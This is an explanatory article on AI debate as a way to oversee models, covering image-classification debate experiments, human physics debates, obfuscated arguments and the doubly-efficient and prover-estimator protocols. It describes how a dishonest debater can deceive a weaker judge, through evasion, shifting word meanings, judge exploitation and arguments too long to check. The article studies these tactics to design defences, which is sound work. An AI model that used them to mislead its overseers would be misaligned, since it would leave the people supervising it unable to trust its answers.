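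Revealing a pixel can settle what colour it is, but not always what it depicts. The debaters may agree that a spot is dark but disagree about whether it is a nose or fur. Whiskers are good evidence of a cat, but a single pale pixel cannot show that the animal has them. In one game, an honest player argued that the animal was a cat because it had a tortoiseshell coat, which cats can have but dogs cannot. A judge who didn't know this would have had to take the player's word for it, and a dishonest player could have made up a similar rule.

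Irving and colleagues built a website for the game and played it informally. They found lying extremely difficult, and the honest player usually won, but they published no win rate and left formal experiments to future work. They usually limited how fast the judge could ask for information, to be fair to the liar, because people find it hard to invent a detailed lie. A capable AI system might find this much easier, so the liars' difficulty in these games is weak evidence about debates between machines.

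### The 2026 experiments with stronger comparisons

The MNIST experiment compared debate only with random pixels, so it could not show whether one well-informed adviser would have helped the judge as much as two opponents. In 2026, researchers rebuilt the game to compare debate with open consultancy. They used MNIST, FashionMNIST (pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs of animals and vehicles). They also made a version of each collection without the simplest statistical differences between the classes.

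Each image had 36 cells, and the judge saw four. In consultancy, an adviser named a class, such as "coat", and revealed all four cells. In debate, a proposer named a class and revealed two cells, while a critic revealed two others to lower the judge's score for that class. The adviser and the proposer each named whichever class would get the best score from the judge, whether or not it was correct. The main measure was how often the named class was correct, because it is the answer a user would receive.

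The first judges were again fixed networks trained on random cells. Because there were only four cells to reveal, a computer could work through every possible game and find the optimal moves.

| Images | Judge's average, no adviser | Open consultancy | Debate in four turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 93.5% | 90.4% | 95.3% |
| MNIST, altered | 94.7% | 72.0% | 93.3% |
| FashionMNIST | 79.4% | 72.6% | 79.6% |
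| FashionMNIST, altered | 72.5% | 50.6% | 73.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 49.1% | 40.9% | 47.8% |
| CIFAR-10, altered | 44.4% | 31.5% | 40.3% |

Debate did better than consultancy on all six collections, by up to 23 percentage points. This is less impressive when compared with the column for the judge's average, where a computer runs the judge on all 58,905 possible selections of four cells, averages the scores and picks the top class. Without any debate, this method was more accurate than debate on three collections and less than two points behind on the other three.

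The adviser did badly because it searched all the selections for the one that made the judge most confident, and sometimes this was a rare selection that made a wrong class look certain. This is called judge exploitation. The experimenters confirmed it by replacing the players with quantilizers, which pick at random from their best few or best several thousand options instead of always taking the best. As the adviser went from random to optimal selection, its accuracy fell by between 3 and 23 points, depending on the images. The proposer's accuracy in debate stayed within about 4 points of where it started. With each method at the selection strength that suited it best, debate was ahead by less than 3 points.

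Nearly optimal play against a fixed judge is therefore dangerous without an opponent. The critic removed most of the danger. The complexity argument predicts that the critic would also let the judge settle harder questions, but there is little sign that it did.

Training on random cells does not prepare a judge for cells chosen to persuade it. The experimenters therefore trained new judges on the games, giving them the correct class after each game while the players adapted to the changing judge. These judges also saw which class the proposer had named. With them, debate lost its lead. On MNIST, the adviser was right 94.4% of the time, the proposer in two-turn debates 93% to 94%, and the proposer in four-turn debates 88% to 89%. The judges had learned to accept the proposer's class almost every time, while penalising false claims enough to make honesty usually worthwhile. Play was less exact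 in these games because the players could examine only 1,296 possibilities per image.

In some of these games, as in Irving and colleagues' original rules, the critic also named a class, which could be the same as the proposer's. If they named the same class, neither had anything to gain by revealing useful cells. Judges who did not see the named classes were right on only about 58% of MNIST images under these rules, slightly less often than with random cells. When the critic could name a class only after all the cells were visible, these judges were right on 81% to 88%.

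A judge trained on the games can also reach correct verdicts from evidence that does not itself support them. *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which each "image" is a pair of numbers. The pairs (1, 2), (3, 4), (5, 6) and so on belong to one class, and (3, 2), (5, 4), (7, 6) and so on to the other. A 2 in second place occurs in both (1, 2) and (3, 2), so by itself it favours neither class. But the honest debater and the judge can use a code in which the debater always reveals the smaller number and the judge assumes the larger of its two possible partners. For (3, 2), the judge sees the 2 and infers the 3. The liar can only repeat the 2 or reveal the 3, which completes the pair. The judge is always right, but someone who did not know the code could not tell the class from the 2.

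Wäldchen and colleagues prevent this by showing the judge one piece of evidence at a time, without revealing whether a helper or an adversary selected it. The adversary can then send the 2 from (1, 2), and a judge that relies on the code wrongly infers (3, 2). In the 2018 MNIST game, no such code could develop because the judge's training ended before the debates began.

The 2026 experiments also tested a minimal form of language. With each cell, a player could send the judge one bit, whose meaning had to emerge during training. Accuracy hardly changed on either of the two image collections, and the proposer used its bits mostly to repeat the class it had already named. Four bits per game leave little room for a claim that an opponent could break into parts and dispute, so the result does not show whether real arguments would have helped.

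## Human debates on physics questions and the problem of obfuscated arguments

In the digit game, the debaters could only reveal pixels. When people debate in words, they can dodge a question, use one term in two senses or hide a mistake in a long explanation. Beth Barnes, Paul Christiano and others at OpenAI studied these tactics in 2019 and 2020 by having people debate physics problems. *Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020) covers the first half year, and *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) covers the later work. When a dishonest debater found a way to win, the researchers changed the rules. This worked several times, until they found a kind of argument that they couldn't think of a rule to stop.

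### The questions, the judges and the target

Most of the questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short problems that need little mathematics but a careful grasp of concepts. For example, if an ice cube containing a large air bubble floats in water, does the water level fall, stay the same or rise when the ice melts? It stays the same, because floating ice displaces its own weight of water and melts into that same weight.

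The judge could read the whole question and went wrong only because the physics was confusing. The debates were therefore closer than the image games to condition 1, in which the judge sees all the material but the question is beyond their ability. Barnes and colleagues had also tried hiding a text from the judge, but they preferred physics because it forced the debaters to use concepts the judge did not know.

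The researchers looked for questions that attentive judges often got wrong and debaters reliably got right. Each question had to have one clear answer, but no single argument could be enough to settle it. They dropped a question about a Slinky, the toy spring, because videos showed what happens but nobody on the team could find a compelling explanation. If a debater knows an answer only from observation, the opponent has no reasoning to attack.

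The debaters were researchers and paid contractors. The first judges came from Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for money. The plan was to show many of them debates made up of free-text statements of up to 350 characters, and to compare their accuracy with their accuracy before reading anything and after reading a single explanation of either the right or the wrong answer. The single-explanation baseline was much like what later experimenters called consultancy.

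The team dropped this plan, partly because the workers rushed. But even very smart and motivated judges, who could talk to the debaters and spent about an hour on a question, did not reliably find the right answer. For later debates, the team accepted only judges who answered all five critical reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics problem wrong.

The new target was for judges to be right more than 90% of the time within ten minutes, and for it to be obvious to all participants that the dishonest side was at a fundamental disadvantage. This is a much higher standard than beating a baseline, and the team could quickly see whether a set of rules was failing to meet it.

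Neither write-up reports how often the judges were right. Both describe tactics that worked in particular debates, which shows that a rule can be exploited but not how often a dishonest debater would succeed in exploiting it. In August 2020, Barnes's *Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol* asked for volunteers who were "very good at argumentation and deception" to play against trained honest debaters. *Debate update*, published four months later, gives no win rates from such contests.

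### Changing the rules to stop dishonest tactics

The dishonest debaters' simplest tactic was to evade questions. In one debate about melting ice, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the ice varied in density. The dishonest debater pretended not to understand and asked a question in return. Judges lost track of which objections each side had answered. Dishonest debaters also did well when they chose how to approach the problem. They could then make a series of true claims within a misleading framework, and the honest debater could only criticise.

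Barnes and colleagues replaced free text with structured rounds. Both debaters simultaneously present an argument of two to four claims, in 250 characters, and then object to parts of the other's argument. A debater can concede or challenge an objection, and one challenged objection becomes the subject of the next round. The judge decides the whole debate based on the last round. The debate is recursive, like the one about primes, except that both sides have to build an argument.

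Structured rounds left the honest debater with no false claim to pick when a dishonest debater made claims that were all true but together suggested something false. The team therefore added a question to every round, asking which answer to the main question was better given the answers in that round. The honest debater could dispute the opponent's answer to this question in the next round and explain why the claims did not support the conclusion.

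The rules also changed so that the judge compares two answers to a question and picks the better one, where previously the debaters had argued about whether a claim was true. Some claims are hard to call true or false, such as "The king of France is bald", since France has no king.

#### Words that change their meaning

Ambiguity was harder to deal with. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that there are five primes up to 10, when there are only four (2, 3, 5 and 7). The debater says that three are no larger than 5 and two are "between 5 and 10". If "between" includes 5, both counts are correct, but the total includes 5 twice. If it does not, the second count is wrong, because only 7 is left. The dishonest debater can wait to see which part the opponent attacks and then choose the meaning that protects it.

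The same thing happened with a question about a melting iceberg that contained air. A debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower, its displacement increases and the water spills over. "The iceberg" could mean the ice alone or the ice together with the air. The ice alone does displace more water after the air escapes, but the water spills only if the total displacement increases, which it doesn't. In 250 characters, the honest debater could not reliably explain this to a judge new to the subject.

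When asked what "the iceberg" means, the dishonest debater can choose the meaning that helps, because by then it is clear which one does. The team's solution was cross-examination. A computer can save a copy of a model when it makes a statement, and the opponent can question that copy later. The copy has no record of the later debate, so it cannot fit its answer to the attack. If it picks one meaning, the honest debater attacks the part of the argument that this meaning makes false. If it answers differently each time, the honest debater can show the judge the contradiction. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use "cross-examination" for a different procedure, in which the judge checks one disputed step of its own calculation.

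Human debaters can't be copied, so the debates needed a substitute for questioning a saved copy of a debater. If a debater's answer surprised the opponent, the debate went back to the original statement and continued from there with its meaning fixed. This required some good faith, because a debater who was losing could keep sending the debate back. Barnes and colleagues also proposed teams of two, in which one teammate reads the debate only up to the disputed statement and then answers the question about it.

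Cross-examination also increases the range of problems that debate can settle in theory. In the proof for PSPACE, Alice writes down the computer's whole memory at each midpoint. If the memory is exponentially large, she cannot write it all down and can only describe it vaguely. Her description may then seem to fit both halves of the computation even though no exact memory state would, and without cross-examination Bob cannot show which half is false.

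With cross-examination, Bob can ask a copy of Alice, taken at the start of the debate, for any single bit of the memory at any step. If the copy's answers are consistent, they form a complete record of the computation, although nobody writes it out. Bob is a copy of the same model, so he knows what those answers would be and can follow the false half down to one faulty step, which involves only a few bits. If the answers are not consistent, he can ask for the same bit several times and show the judge that the answers conflict.

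Barnes and colleagues conclude that a polynomial-time judge can then settle problems in NEXP, the class of yes-or-no problems where every yes answer has a solution that a computer can check in exponential time. NEXP contains PSPACE, and the solutions may be far too long to write down.

The team also suspects that the game has no equilibrium. A dishonest debater does best when its answers are unpredictable to its opponent but consistent among its own copies, and these goals conflict because the opponent is also a copy. Without an equilibrium, training might never settle on a stable strategy, honest or dishonest.

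#### Paying to choose the next topic

A recursive debate needs a way to choose which disagreement to pursue. Barnes explained in an interview with Filan (2021) that a judge who hears two physicists accuse each other of a mistake cannot tell which accusation to look into, although the physicists know. But if the rules pick a debater at random to choose, the dishonest one can return to the same question every time its turn comes, and the debate never reaches a final step.

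Under the next rule, a debater had to give up a small part of their score to choose. If both offered, one was picked at random, and if neither did, the debate ended. An honest debater who knows where the mistake is can give up points a few times, reach the mistake and win back more than they lost. A dishonest debater who attacks a sound argument keeps losing points because there is no mistake to find.

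The last of these changes dealt with overconfidence. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and the honest debater says 98% while the dishonest one says 99.99%. If the judge rewards whoever gave the actual outcome the higher probability, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano instead used a scoring rule that measures how strongly the outcome favours one debater's probabilities over the other's. On a logarithmic scale, the dishonest debater gains about 0.02 points when the claim is true and loses about 5.3 when it is false, an average loss of nearly 0.09 points. A debater who maximises its expected score should therefore state the probability it believes.

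### Mistakes that neither debater can find

Being able to choose the next topic helps an honest debater only if the debater knows where the mistake is. Barnes ran into this problem when she played both sides of a debate about two pipes that squirt water. She knew that without friction both jets had to reach equally far, because a difference would make a perpetual motion machine possible. As the dishonest debater, she used Bernoulli's principle (faster-flowing water has lower pressure) to argue that one jet would reach further. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure that this was wrong but could not point to the error.

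She could have answered with the perpetual motion argument, which is shorter and perhaps more convincing. But then the judge would have had to weigh two whole arguments against each other, which debate is supposed to make unnecessary.

Barnes and Christiano call an argument obfuscated when both debaters know that its conclusion is wrong but neither can find a faulty step. The argument is too long to search, and only a few of its steps are faulty, though enough to invalidate it.

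#### Factoring a large number

Their simplest illustration is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. When they wrote, nobody knew what those primes were. The question is whether the number has any prime factors besides itself. The honest debater says yes and gives a test that can show a number is not prime without finding its factors, along with a proof that the test works.

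The dishonest debater says no, picks some number *X*, and claims both that there is no prime factor smaller than *X* and that there is none larger. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but not which one. Someone who could always tell could factor the number, because about a thousand such choices, each halving the range, would lead to the smaller prime. If the honest debater guesses, the dishonest one splits the chosen range again and makes two new claims. The debate will almost certainly end at a range that really contains no factor.

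The prime-counting debate worked because Bob knew the true count for every range. Barnes and colleagues considered debaters who can count exactly only in small ranges and must estimate in larger ones. Suppose there are 1,024 small ranges and Alice's total is too high by eight. She can overstate the count by one in eight of the ranges and give correct counts for the other 1,016. Bob's estimates are too rough for him to identify which half is wrong at each stage. If he guesses, he reaches a false count in one of every 128 debates on average.

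#### A streetcar on a smaller circle

Barnes and Christiano did not think the factoring example would itself defeat debate, because a judge could learn to distrust arguments of that form. They were more worried about their physics questions. A student, 15ongm, quoted one of these on Physics Forums. A streetcar coasts without friction around a large circular track and then switches to a smaller one, and the question is whether its speed increases, decreases or stays the same.

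The streetcar's speed stays the same, according to an answer key from UC Santa Barbara. The rails push the streetcar sideways, which changes its direction but does no work on it. People may wrongly conclude that it speeds up by comparing it to a skater who spins faster when she pulls in her arms.

The dishonest debater's argument for "it speeds up" is a tree of questions. The top level has two smaller questions, both answered "yes", and those answers together are supposed to imply the conclusion. Each answer rests on further questions, and so on down to claims that the judge could decide. The argument fails if any answer does not follow from the ones below it, or if any answer at the bottom is clearly wrong. Barnes and Christiano saw no easy way to find the flaw other than to examine every question in the tree. They could not tell at the early branches which half contained the flaw.

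The honest debater may be certain of the answer because the rails do no work, but this reasoning bypasses the whole tree and does not show which of the two "yes" answers at the top is wrong. One reader remarked on a similar tree, about a ball on a string, that the honest debater's probabilities were just what someone would give if they knew only that the conclusion was false. Each branch of an obfuscated argument splits a false claim into parts, one of which must be false, but the debaters know nothing that would help them identify which one.

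#### One faulty claim among 1,024

In a tree where every claim rests on two others, ten levels of branching lead to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 claims at the bottom. If exactly one of them is false, a debater who could recognise the false half each time would reach it in ten choices. A debater who has to guess, as Bob would without the true counts of primes, would find it on average once in 1,024 debates. The honest debater also pays for each choice and nearly always ends at a sound claim, so the payments meant to protect it now put it at a disadvantage.

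The judge learns almost nothing from such a debate. Suppose the judge initially thinks the argument is equally likely to be sound or to contain one false claim, then checks one of its 1,024 claims at random and finds it true. That result was certain if the argument is sound, and had a 1,023 in 1,024 chance if it is not, so the probability of a flaw falls from 50% to 49.98%. To be 90% sure that the argument is sound, the judge would have to check 911 of the claims.

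An argument is easier to check if its conclusion still holds despite a few mistakes. If at least 100 of the 1,024 claims must be false for the conclusion to fail, then when it does fail, 30 claims picked at random will include a false one about 95% of the time. Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge may be able to trust only arguments that are small enough to search for errors or robust enough to check by sampling their claims.

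### Honest arguments can look the same

A judge who rejected every long, fragile argument would also reject many honest ones. Barnes and Christiano began to write out an honest argument for the streetcar question. With less than half of it expanded, it already had around 30 claims, and an error in any of many places could have undermined it. At the bottom of the argument, the largest gap between the two debaters' probabilities was about 100% against 96%. To side with the honest debater, the judge would often have had to be at least 99% confident about a point of physics. That is probably too much to ask, so condition 3, a correct decision on the final step, is in doubt.

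A dishonest debater who faces an argument like this can say that it must contain a mistake but is too long for them to say where, which is what an honest debater says about an obfuscated argument. If the judge checks one claim, it will be true in the honest argument and almost certainly true in the obfuscated one.

Honest experts often cannot present the reasoning that led them to an answer, so it is hard to expose an obfuscated argument by showing that nobody arrived at the answer that way. Physicists take shortcuts that they trust from experience, and a judge without that experience will ask for a justification. The honest debater then has to build a longer argument out of simpler steps, and may not know it well enough to notice an error in it.

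The debaters could also argue about whether an argument is obfuscated. This would succeed if the honest debater could convince the judge that an equally skilled opponent would have found any flaw. This seems feasible for the proof that a primality test works. In physics, though, the honest debater may be relying on a feeling, developed over many similar problems, that one approach to the question is clean and the other messy, and the judge cannot check that feeling.

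The difficulty affects any knowledge that comes from seeing many examples. Barnes gave Filan the example of two debaters who disagree, based on past experience, about whether physics problems are easier to solve with energy or with forces. In principle they could go through the past cases together. One could claim that a method worked in a certain share of the first half, and the other could dispute that figure. But a model has no record of how well each method worked on each part of its training data, so neither debater could show where the other's count is wrong.

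### What debaters with limited computing power can establish

The theorems about PSPACE and NEXP assume debaters with unlimited computation, which nobody expected real debaters to have. The hope was that a model would represent a problem cleverly and could spell out only the parts its opponent disputed, even if the full argument in human terms was exponentially long. Barnes and Christiano came to think this was too optimistic. If the debaters are limited to polynomial time, they write, then "we can only trust conclusions in MA."

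MA stands for Merlin and Arthur, names that Wäldchen and colleagues also used for their classifiers. Merlin, who is very powerful, sends one message, and Arthur checks it in polynomial time and may make random choices. A yes-or-no problem is in MA if, when the answer is yes, there is a message that Arthur accepts with probability at least two thirds, and when the answer is no, there is no message that he accepts with probability greater than one third. Arthur can repeat the check to make the chance of error as small as he likes.

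Every problem in NP is also in MA, since Arthur can ignore his random choices, and MA lies within PSPACE. MA corresponds to a debate in which Alice makes a single statement before the verdict and the judge can toss coins. Long debates were supposed to let the judge decide much harder problems.

A debater limited to polynomial time can write out only an argument of polynomial length. If the argument is longer, the debater may be unable to tell which part is false, so a debate along one branch of it proves little. One reader of *Debate update* suggested that both debaters first write down their complete arguments, then look for unsupported sentences in each other's. The reply was that this works only for arguments short enough to write down, which is the limit that the complexity class MA describes. With enough computing power to check that many steps, a model trained to imitate the judge could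 check them all without a debate.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) describes the same problem more formally. A model may have learned to answer a question in a few steps when a person would need many. The debaters could avoid most of the work by expanding only the disputed steps into human terms. But if one of the model's answers is wrong and neither debater knows which, the opponent has to check them all, so the debaters no longer avoid that work.

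A polynomial amount of text can still be far more than a person could read, so debate still has some use despite this limit. Barnes and Christiano think that debate may let people verify arguments too large to understand unaided, as long as the arguments are small compared with the computing power spent on training. But they believe that many important decisions cannot be justified by arguments that are small or robust enough. An expert may have good reason to be 90% confident in an answer but be unable to write out, in a reasonable time, a case that a layperson could verify step by step.

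### How common such arguments might be

Earlier researchers, including Irving, had already pointed out that optimal play can be beyond the debaters' computing power. The physics debates added the observation that people can produce obfuscated arguments in ordinary language, for every physics question the team was studying. The evidence is informal. Barnes told Filan in April 2021 that she and her colleagues "haven't robustly experimentally shown" it. They had come up with a number of such arguments and "eyeballed" them, and she did not think others necessarily had to believe the result, though she was pessimistic herself. When a reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws in the published trees, the answer was "not systematically". A specialist who had never seen the argument might find the mistake quickly. But people are probably not very good at building such arguments,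 and a trained model could be much better.

*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) presents a protocol designed to withstand obfuscation. In a June 2025 comment on it, Barnes gave two reasons for hope.

One possibility is that obfuscated arguments are seldom a problem in practice. They may be hard to construct for most claims, and Barnes considers it plausible that the general method she described in 2020 fails under fairly weak assumptions about how the debaters' knowledge is structured. Even where they can be constructed, the honest debater may usually have a short argument that holds up even if one step is in doubt. Barnes suspects that the honest debaters in her experiments may have used the wrong tactics and could have relied more on independent lines of evidence. But she also finds it easy to think of exceptions. For example, a model might learn to translate between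 two languages from separate texts in each, without ever seeing a translation, and would then have no short argument for why a sentence means what it does. Irving agreed with her assessment and added that later experiments had been too weak to detect the problem.

Her other hope is for a protocol that can tell whether the debaters would be able to find a flaw if there were one. In the proof about the primality test, the debaters understand the mathematics well enough to see quickly whether a lemma is correct, so their failure to find a mistake is evidence that there is none. They have no such understanding when someone divides the possible factors of RSA-2048 into ranges, so failing to find the false claim there is not evidence that the argument is sound. A judge who could distinguish these cases could trust a long and fragile argument in the first and reject it in the second. The protocol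 would still not cover what a model knows but cannot support with any argument that people can follow.

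## Debate protocols designed to withstand obfuscated arguments

An obfuscated argument works because it is too long for anyone to check in full. One remedy is to allow only arguments that the debaters can write out and check completely. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) worked out what debate can achieve under this restriction. They call the method doubly efficient because it limits the honest debater's work as well as the judge's.

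### Writing out every step

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether caffeine helps college students learn. She plans to search the literature, discard studies with clear methodological flaws and analyse the rest. Deciding whether a flaw is clear takes human judgement. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore model the plan as a computation that can send yes-or-no questions to a person at any step. The person is a black box, so the computation receives answers but has no access to how the person reached them.

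In the simplest version, Alice writes out the whole computation. Wherever the plan calls for a human judgement, she predicts what the person would say. Bob points to one step he thinks is wrong. The judge checks only that step, asking a person at most one question, and Alice wins if the step is right.

Bob can check each step separately, so he finds any false step Alice has made by going through the transcript. The honest debater therefore needs little more computation than it takes to solve the problem, and wins even if the dishonest debater has unlimited computation. The judge asks people the same number of questions whether the computation has a thousand steps or a billion. The debaters' own predictions don't count towards this number, because they come from what the models learned in training.

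The table gives the bounds, up to constant factors, for a computation of *T* steps. *S* is the memory the computation uses, *l* is the length of a question to a person, and *K* measures how sensitive the result is to small changes in the judgements.

| Kind of debate | Honest debater's steps | Judge's steps | Questions to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halving, as in the PSPACE proof | *T* log *T* | *S* log *T* | constant |
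| Full transcript | *T* log *T* | *l* log *T* | constant |
| Full transcript, random judgements | *K*²*T* log *T* | *K*² + *l* log *T* | *K*² |

In the last two rows, the judge reads only part of the transcript, and the debaters can question copies of each other that have not seen the debate. The same methods work when Alice has to come up with the plan herself. She first writes down the plan and her reasons for it, and then the steps for checking it and carrying it out.

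The opponent is necessary because human judgement is a black box. A single powerful prover can convince a weak judge of the correct answer to any problem in PSPACE if the problem has a precise mathematical definition, but this does not hold in general when the computation uses a black box.

### Judgements that vary from person to person

People disagree about what counts as a clear flaw, so Alice predicts a probability instead of a single answer. Suppose she says that 75% of people would find a study flawed. The debaters then choose an answer at random, with a 75% chance of "flawed". To do this, each picks a number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. They add the two numbers, drop any whole part, and choose "flawed" if the result is below 0.75. If either debater picks at random, the result is random, so the other can't steer it. The computation continues with the chosen answer.

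Bob can stop the debate if he thinks a probability is wrong. The judge then puts the question to many people and decides for Alice if the share who call the study flawed is close enough to 75%.

Alice might still cheat by shifting many probabilities, each by too little to notice. Under the theorem, if no probability is off by more than some amount, the probability of the final answer is off by at most *K* times that amount. A plan that succeeds only if 100 separate judgements all come out "yes" has a *K* of about 100. The bound on questions to people is proportional to *K*², or about 10,000, so the judge would do better to ask all 100 questions directly. Debate saves human effort only when *K* is much smaller than the square root of *T*.

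The constants that the table leaves out are also large. In the published protocol, the judge draws about 20 million samples even when *K* is 1. The theorem describes how the required work grows, but nobody could run the protocol with constants this large. For a single debate, it guarantees only that the judge says "yes" with probability at least 3/5 when that is the right answer and at most 2/5 when it is not. Repeating the debate widens this gap.

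### Arguments too long to write out

Doubly-efficient debate avoids obfuscation by covering only computations that a person could have verified by reading the whole transcript. This restriction gives up most of what made recursive debate attractive. Barnes and Christiano had concluded that polynomial-time debaters could establish only results in MA, and this method stays within that limit.

The version of an argument that people could check may be far too long to write. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* concedes that for a shortcut learned from training data, this version might be as long as the data. If spelling out a computation squares its length, a million steps become a trillion. Expanding only the disputed parts would avoid this length, but it brings back the problem of obfuscated arguments.

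One proposed repair was to let Bob test whether Alice can solve the kind of subproblem she claims to have solved. If she says that certain ranges contain no factor of a large number, Bob can multiply two primes of his own and ask a fresh copy of her about the product. He knows the factors, so he can expose a false answer. For this to work, Bob must produce problem-solution pairs whose problems Alice cannot tell from the real ones. For some problems based on cryptographic hash functions, producing even one such pair is infeasible. A reader also objected that the copy could answer "I don't know". The reply was that the debate would need a proof that the two problems are equally hard, and that nobody knew how to supply one.

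### Prover-estimator debate, move by move

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) returns to recursive debate, but Bob, the estimator, now estimates how likely each subclaim is to be true instead of having to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, has to show that one of his estimates is wrong.

A programmer who reviews one giant function may be sure that it contains bugs without being able to point to any. A debater in the same position loses an ordinary recursive debate, but under this protocol the debater only has to say how doubtful each part of the argument is.

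1. Alice answers the question "yes" or "no".
2. Bob states the probability that "yes" is correct. A computer draws an answer with that probability, and Alice earns a small reward if it matches hers.
3. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right. She also splits the claim into subclaims.
4. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on each other. For instance, he can say that exactly one of them is false and that it is equally likely to be any of them.
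5. The computer draws a "true" or "false" for each subclaim from Bob's probabilities and works out whether the current claim would then hold. This is the consistency check. Alice gains if the result differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction she named, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
6. Alice picks the subclaim that she thinks Bob has misjudged most. It becomes the current claim, and the debate returns to move 3.

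At the final step, the claim is not split further. Alice again says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the judge decides whether the claim is true. Her reward is the difference between the verdict and Bob's probability, counted as a loss if she named the wrong direction. Bob loses whatever Alice gains.

The rewards grow by a fixed factor from round to round. With a factor of 4 and one round of splitting, the initial reward is worth 1/16, the consistency check up to 1/4, and the judge's verdict up to 1.

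### Why lying earns about nothing

Suppose Alice defends a false conclusion with an argument that depends on ten subclaims all being true. One is false, but neither she nor her opponent, Bob, knows which. In ordinary recursive debate, Bob would have to guess which one to challenge.

In prover-estimator debate, Bob gives the conclusion a probability of zero and says that exactly one of the ten subclaims is false, so each is 90% likely to be true. These estimates are consistent. Alice must then pick a subclaim and say whether 90% is too high or too low. If she says it is too low and the judge examines that subclaim next, she gains 0.1 in nine cases out of ten and loses 0.9 in the tenth, which averages zero. Saying "too high" also averages zero, so Bob has defeated the argument without finding the flaw.

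The protocol is sound, meaning that for any strategy a dishonest prover uses, some estimator can keep the prover's average reward close to zero. If a prover lies on only some questions, the limit on the average reward is proportional to the share of questions answered correctly.

In the proof, Brown-Cohen and colleagues construct estimates that Alice cannot tell from the truth. They first give every combination of true and false subclaims the same probability. Whenever Alice has a strategy that would profit from the current estimates, they adjust the estimates to remove that profit, until no such strategy is left. The number of corrections is bounded, which limits how much computation Bob needs compared with Alice.

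But nobody can carry out this construction, because each correction uses the true answers. It proves that a good estimator of limited size exists, but training would still have to find one. The limit is also high, because the bound on Bob's computation includes a factor of 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of subclaims per round. Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat *q* as a constant, but with 12 subclaims the factor is about 69 billion. A trained estimator might need far less computation, though the theorem does not guarantee this.

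### Why the truth needs a stable argument

Soundness alone would be easy to achieve, because a judge who rejected everything would never reward a lie. The protocol also needs completeness, which means that an honest prover can win. Whether she can depends on the structure of her argument.

Suppose Alice truthfully claims that most of 12 studies show that a drug works. Eight of them do, one more than the seven needed for a majority. Bob can be honest, or he can deny her claim in either of two ways.

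| Bob's estimates | Initial reward | Consistency check | Judge's verdict | Alice's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest throughout | 1/16 | 0 | 0 | 1/16 |
| Denies the claim, then is honest about the studies | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Denies the claim and doubts the studies to match | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

In the last row, Bob claims that two of the eight supporting studies, chosen at random, are flawed. The remaining six are not a majority, so he passes the consistency check. But he has given each of the eight a 75% probability of being sound, when all of them are. Alice picks one, the judge confirms that it is sound, and she gains 1/4. Either way, Bob loses more by lying than by being honest.

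If Alice's argument instead consists of 100 steps that must all be correct, Bob can deny the conclusion by saying that one step is false and is equally likely to be any of them. He therefore gives each step a 99% probability of being correct, and Alice gains only 1/100 when the judge confirms one. That is less than the 1/16 Bob would have lost by being honest, so he is better off lying.

These arguments differ in their stability. An argument is ρ-stable if errors of at most ε in the probabilities of its subclaims change the probability of its conclusion by at most ρ times ε. For the argument that relies on a majority of studies, ρ is 4, because an error of 25% on each supporting study can overturn the conclusion. For the argument with 100 necessary steps, ρ is 100. The rewards must grow by a factor of ρ each round to keep Bob honest. With ρ at 100 and one round of splitting, honest play would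 earn Alice only 1/10,000.

Ordinary uncertainty has a similar effect, since small doubts accumulate when every step is necessary. If each of 100 steps is independently 99% likely to be correct, the whole argument is correct with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Repeated majority votes can reduce doubt instead. Suppose a claim holds if at least two of three independent pieces of evidence are sound, and each is sound with probability 90%. All three are sound 72.9% of the time and exactly two are sound 24.3% of the time, so the claim holds with probability 97.2%. If three such claims support a larger one by majority vote, the larger claim holds with probability 99.8%.

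Only completeness requires stability. A dishonest prover cannot profit from a fragile argument, however fragile, against an estimator whose probabilities she cannot distinguish from the true ones. An honest prover with a fragile argument has no such protection against a dishonest estimator. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore describe stability as a condition for usefulness rather than safety, since without it the debate may fail to establish a true claim but does not reward a false one.

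An exception arises when the debaters use majority votes to make an argument stable, because safety then depends on the evidence being independent. If three studies are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, their majority is right 97% of the time. Studies that share a faulty data set may all fail together, which lowers the figure to 90%. If the errors always occur in pairs, it falls to 85%. The protocol does not check whether the evidence is independent. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction* addresses this problem, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues had left open. Brown-Cohen and colleagues have also corrected an error in the main theorem of their first preprint. The definition of stability given here is the corrected one, which allows for errors that occur together.

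### A simpler protocol for the same problems

Prover-estimator debate guarantees honest answers only on average over many questions, and it requires Bob to adapt to Alice's particular way of lying. In 2026, Li and colleagues proposed a protocol that removes both limitations and works for the same stable arguments.

Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob either shows that the argument is too sensitive to errors, in which case Alice loses, or picks a subclaim at random to debate next. In the drug example, suppose Alice is lying and at most six of the 12 studies support her claim. At least two of the eight she lists are then false, so a random pick has at least a one in four chance of exposing her. Eleven independent picks would expose her more than 95% of the time. If she claimed that 50 of 99 papers support a conclusion, a single error among the 50 would leave her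 without a majority, so Bob could object that the argument is too sensitive to errors instead of checking all 50.

When arguments split several times, the number of debates needed grows like ρ*ᵈ*, where *d* is the number of levels. With ρ at 4 and five levels, that is about 1,000 debates, compared with nearly 250,000 subclaims at the bottom if each claim splits into 12. Honesty is each debater's best strategy on every question, whatever the other does, and Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable.

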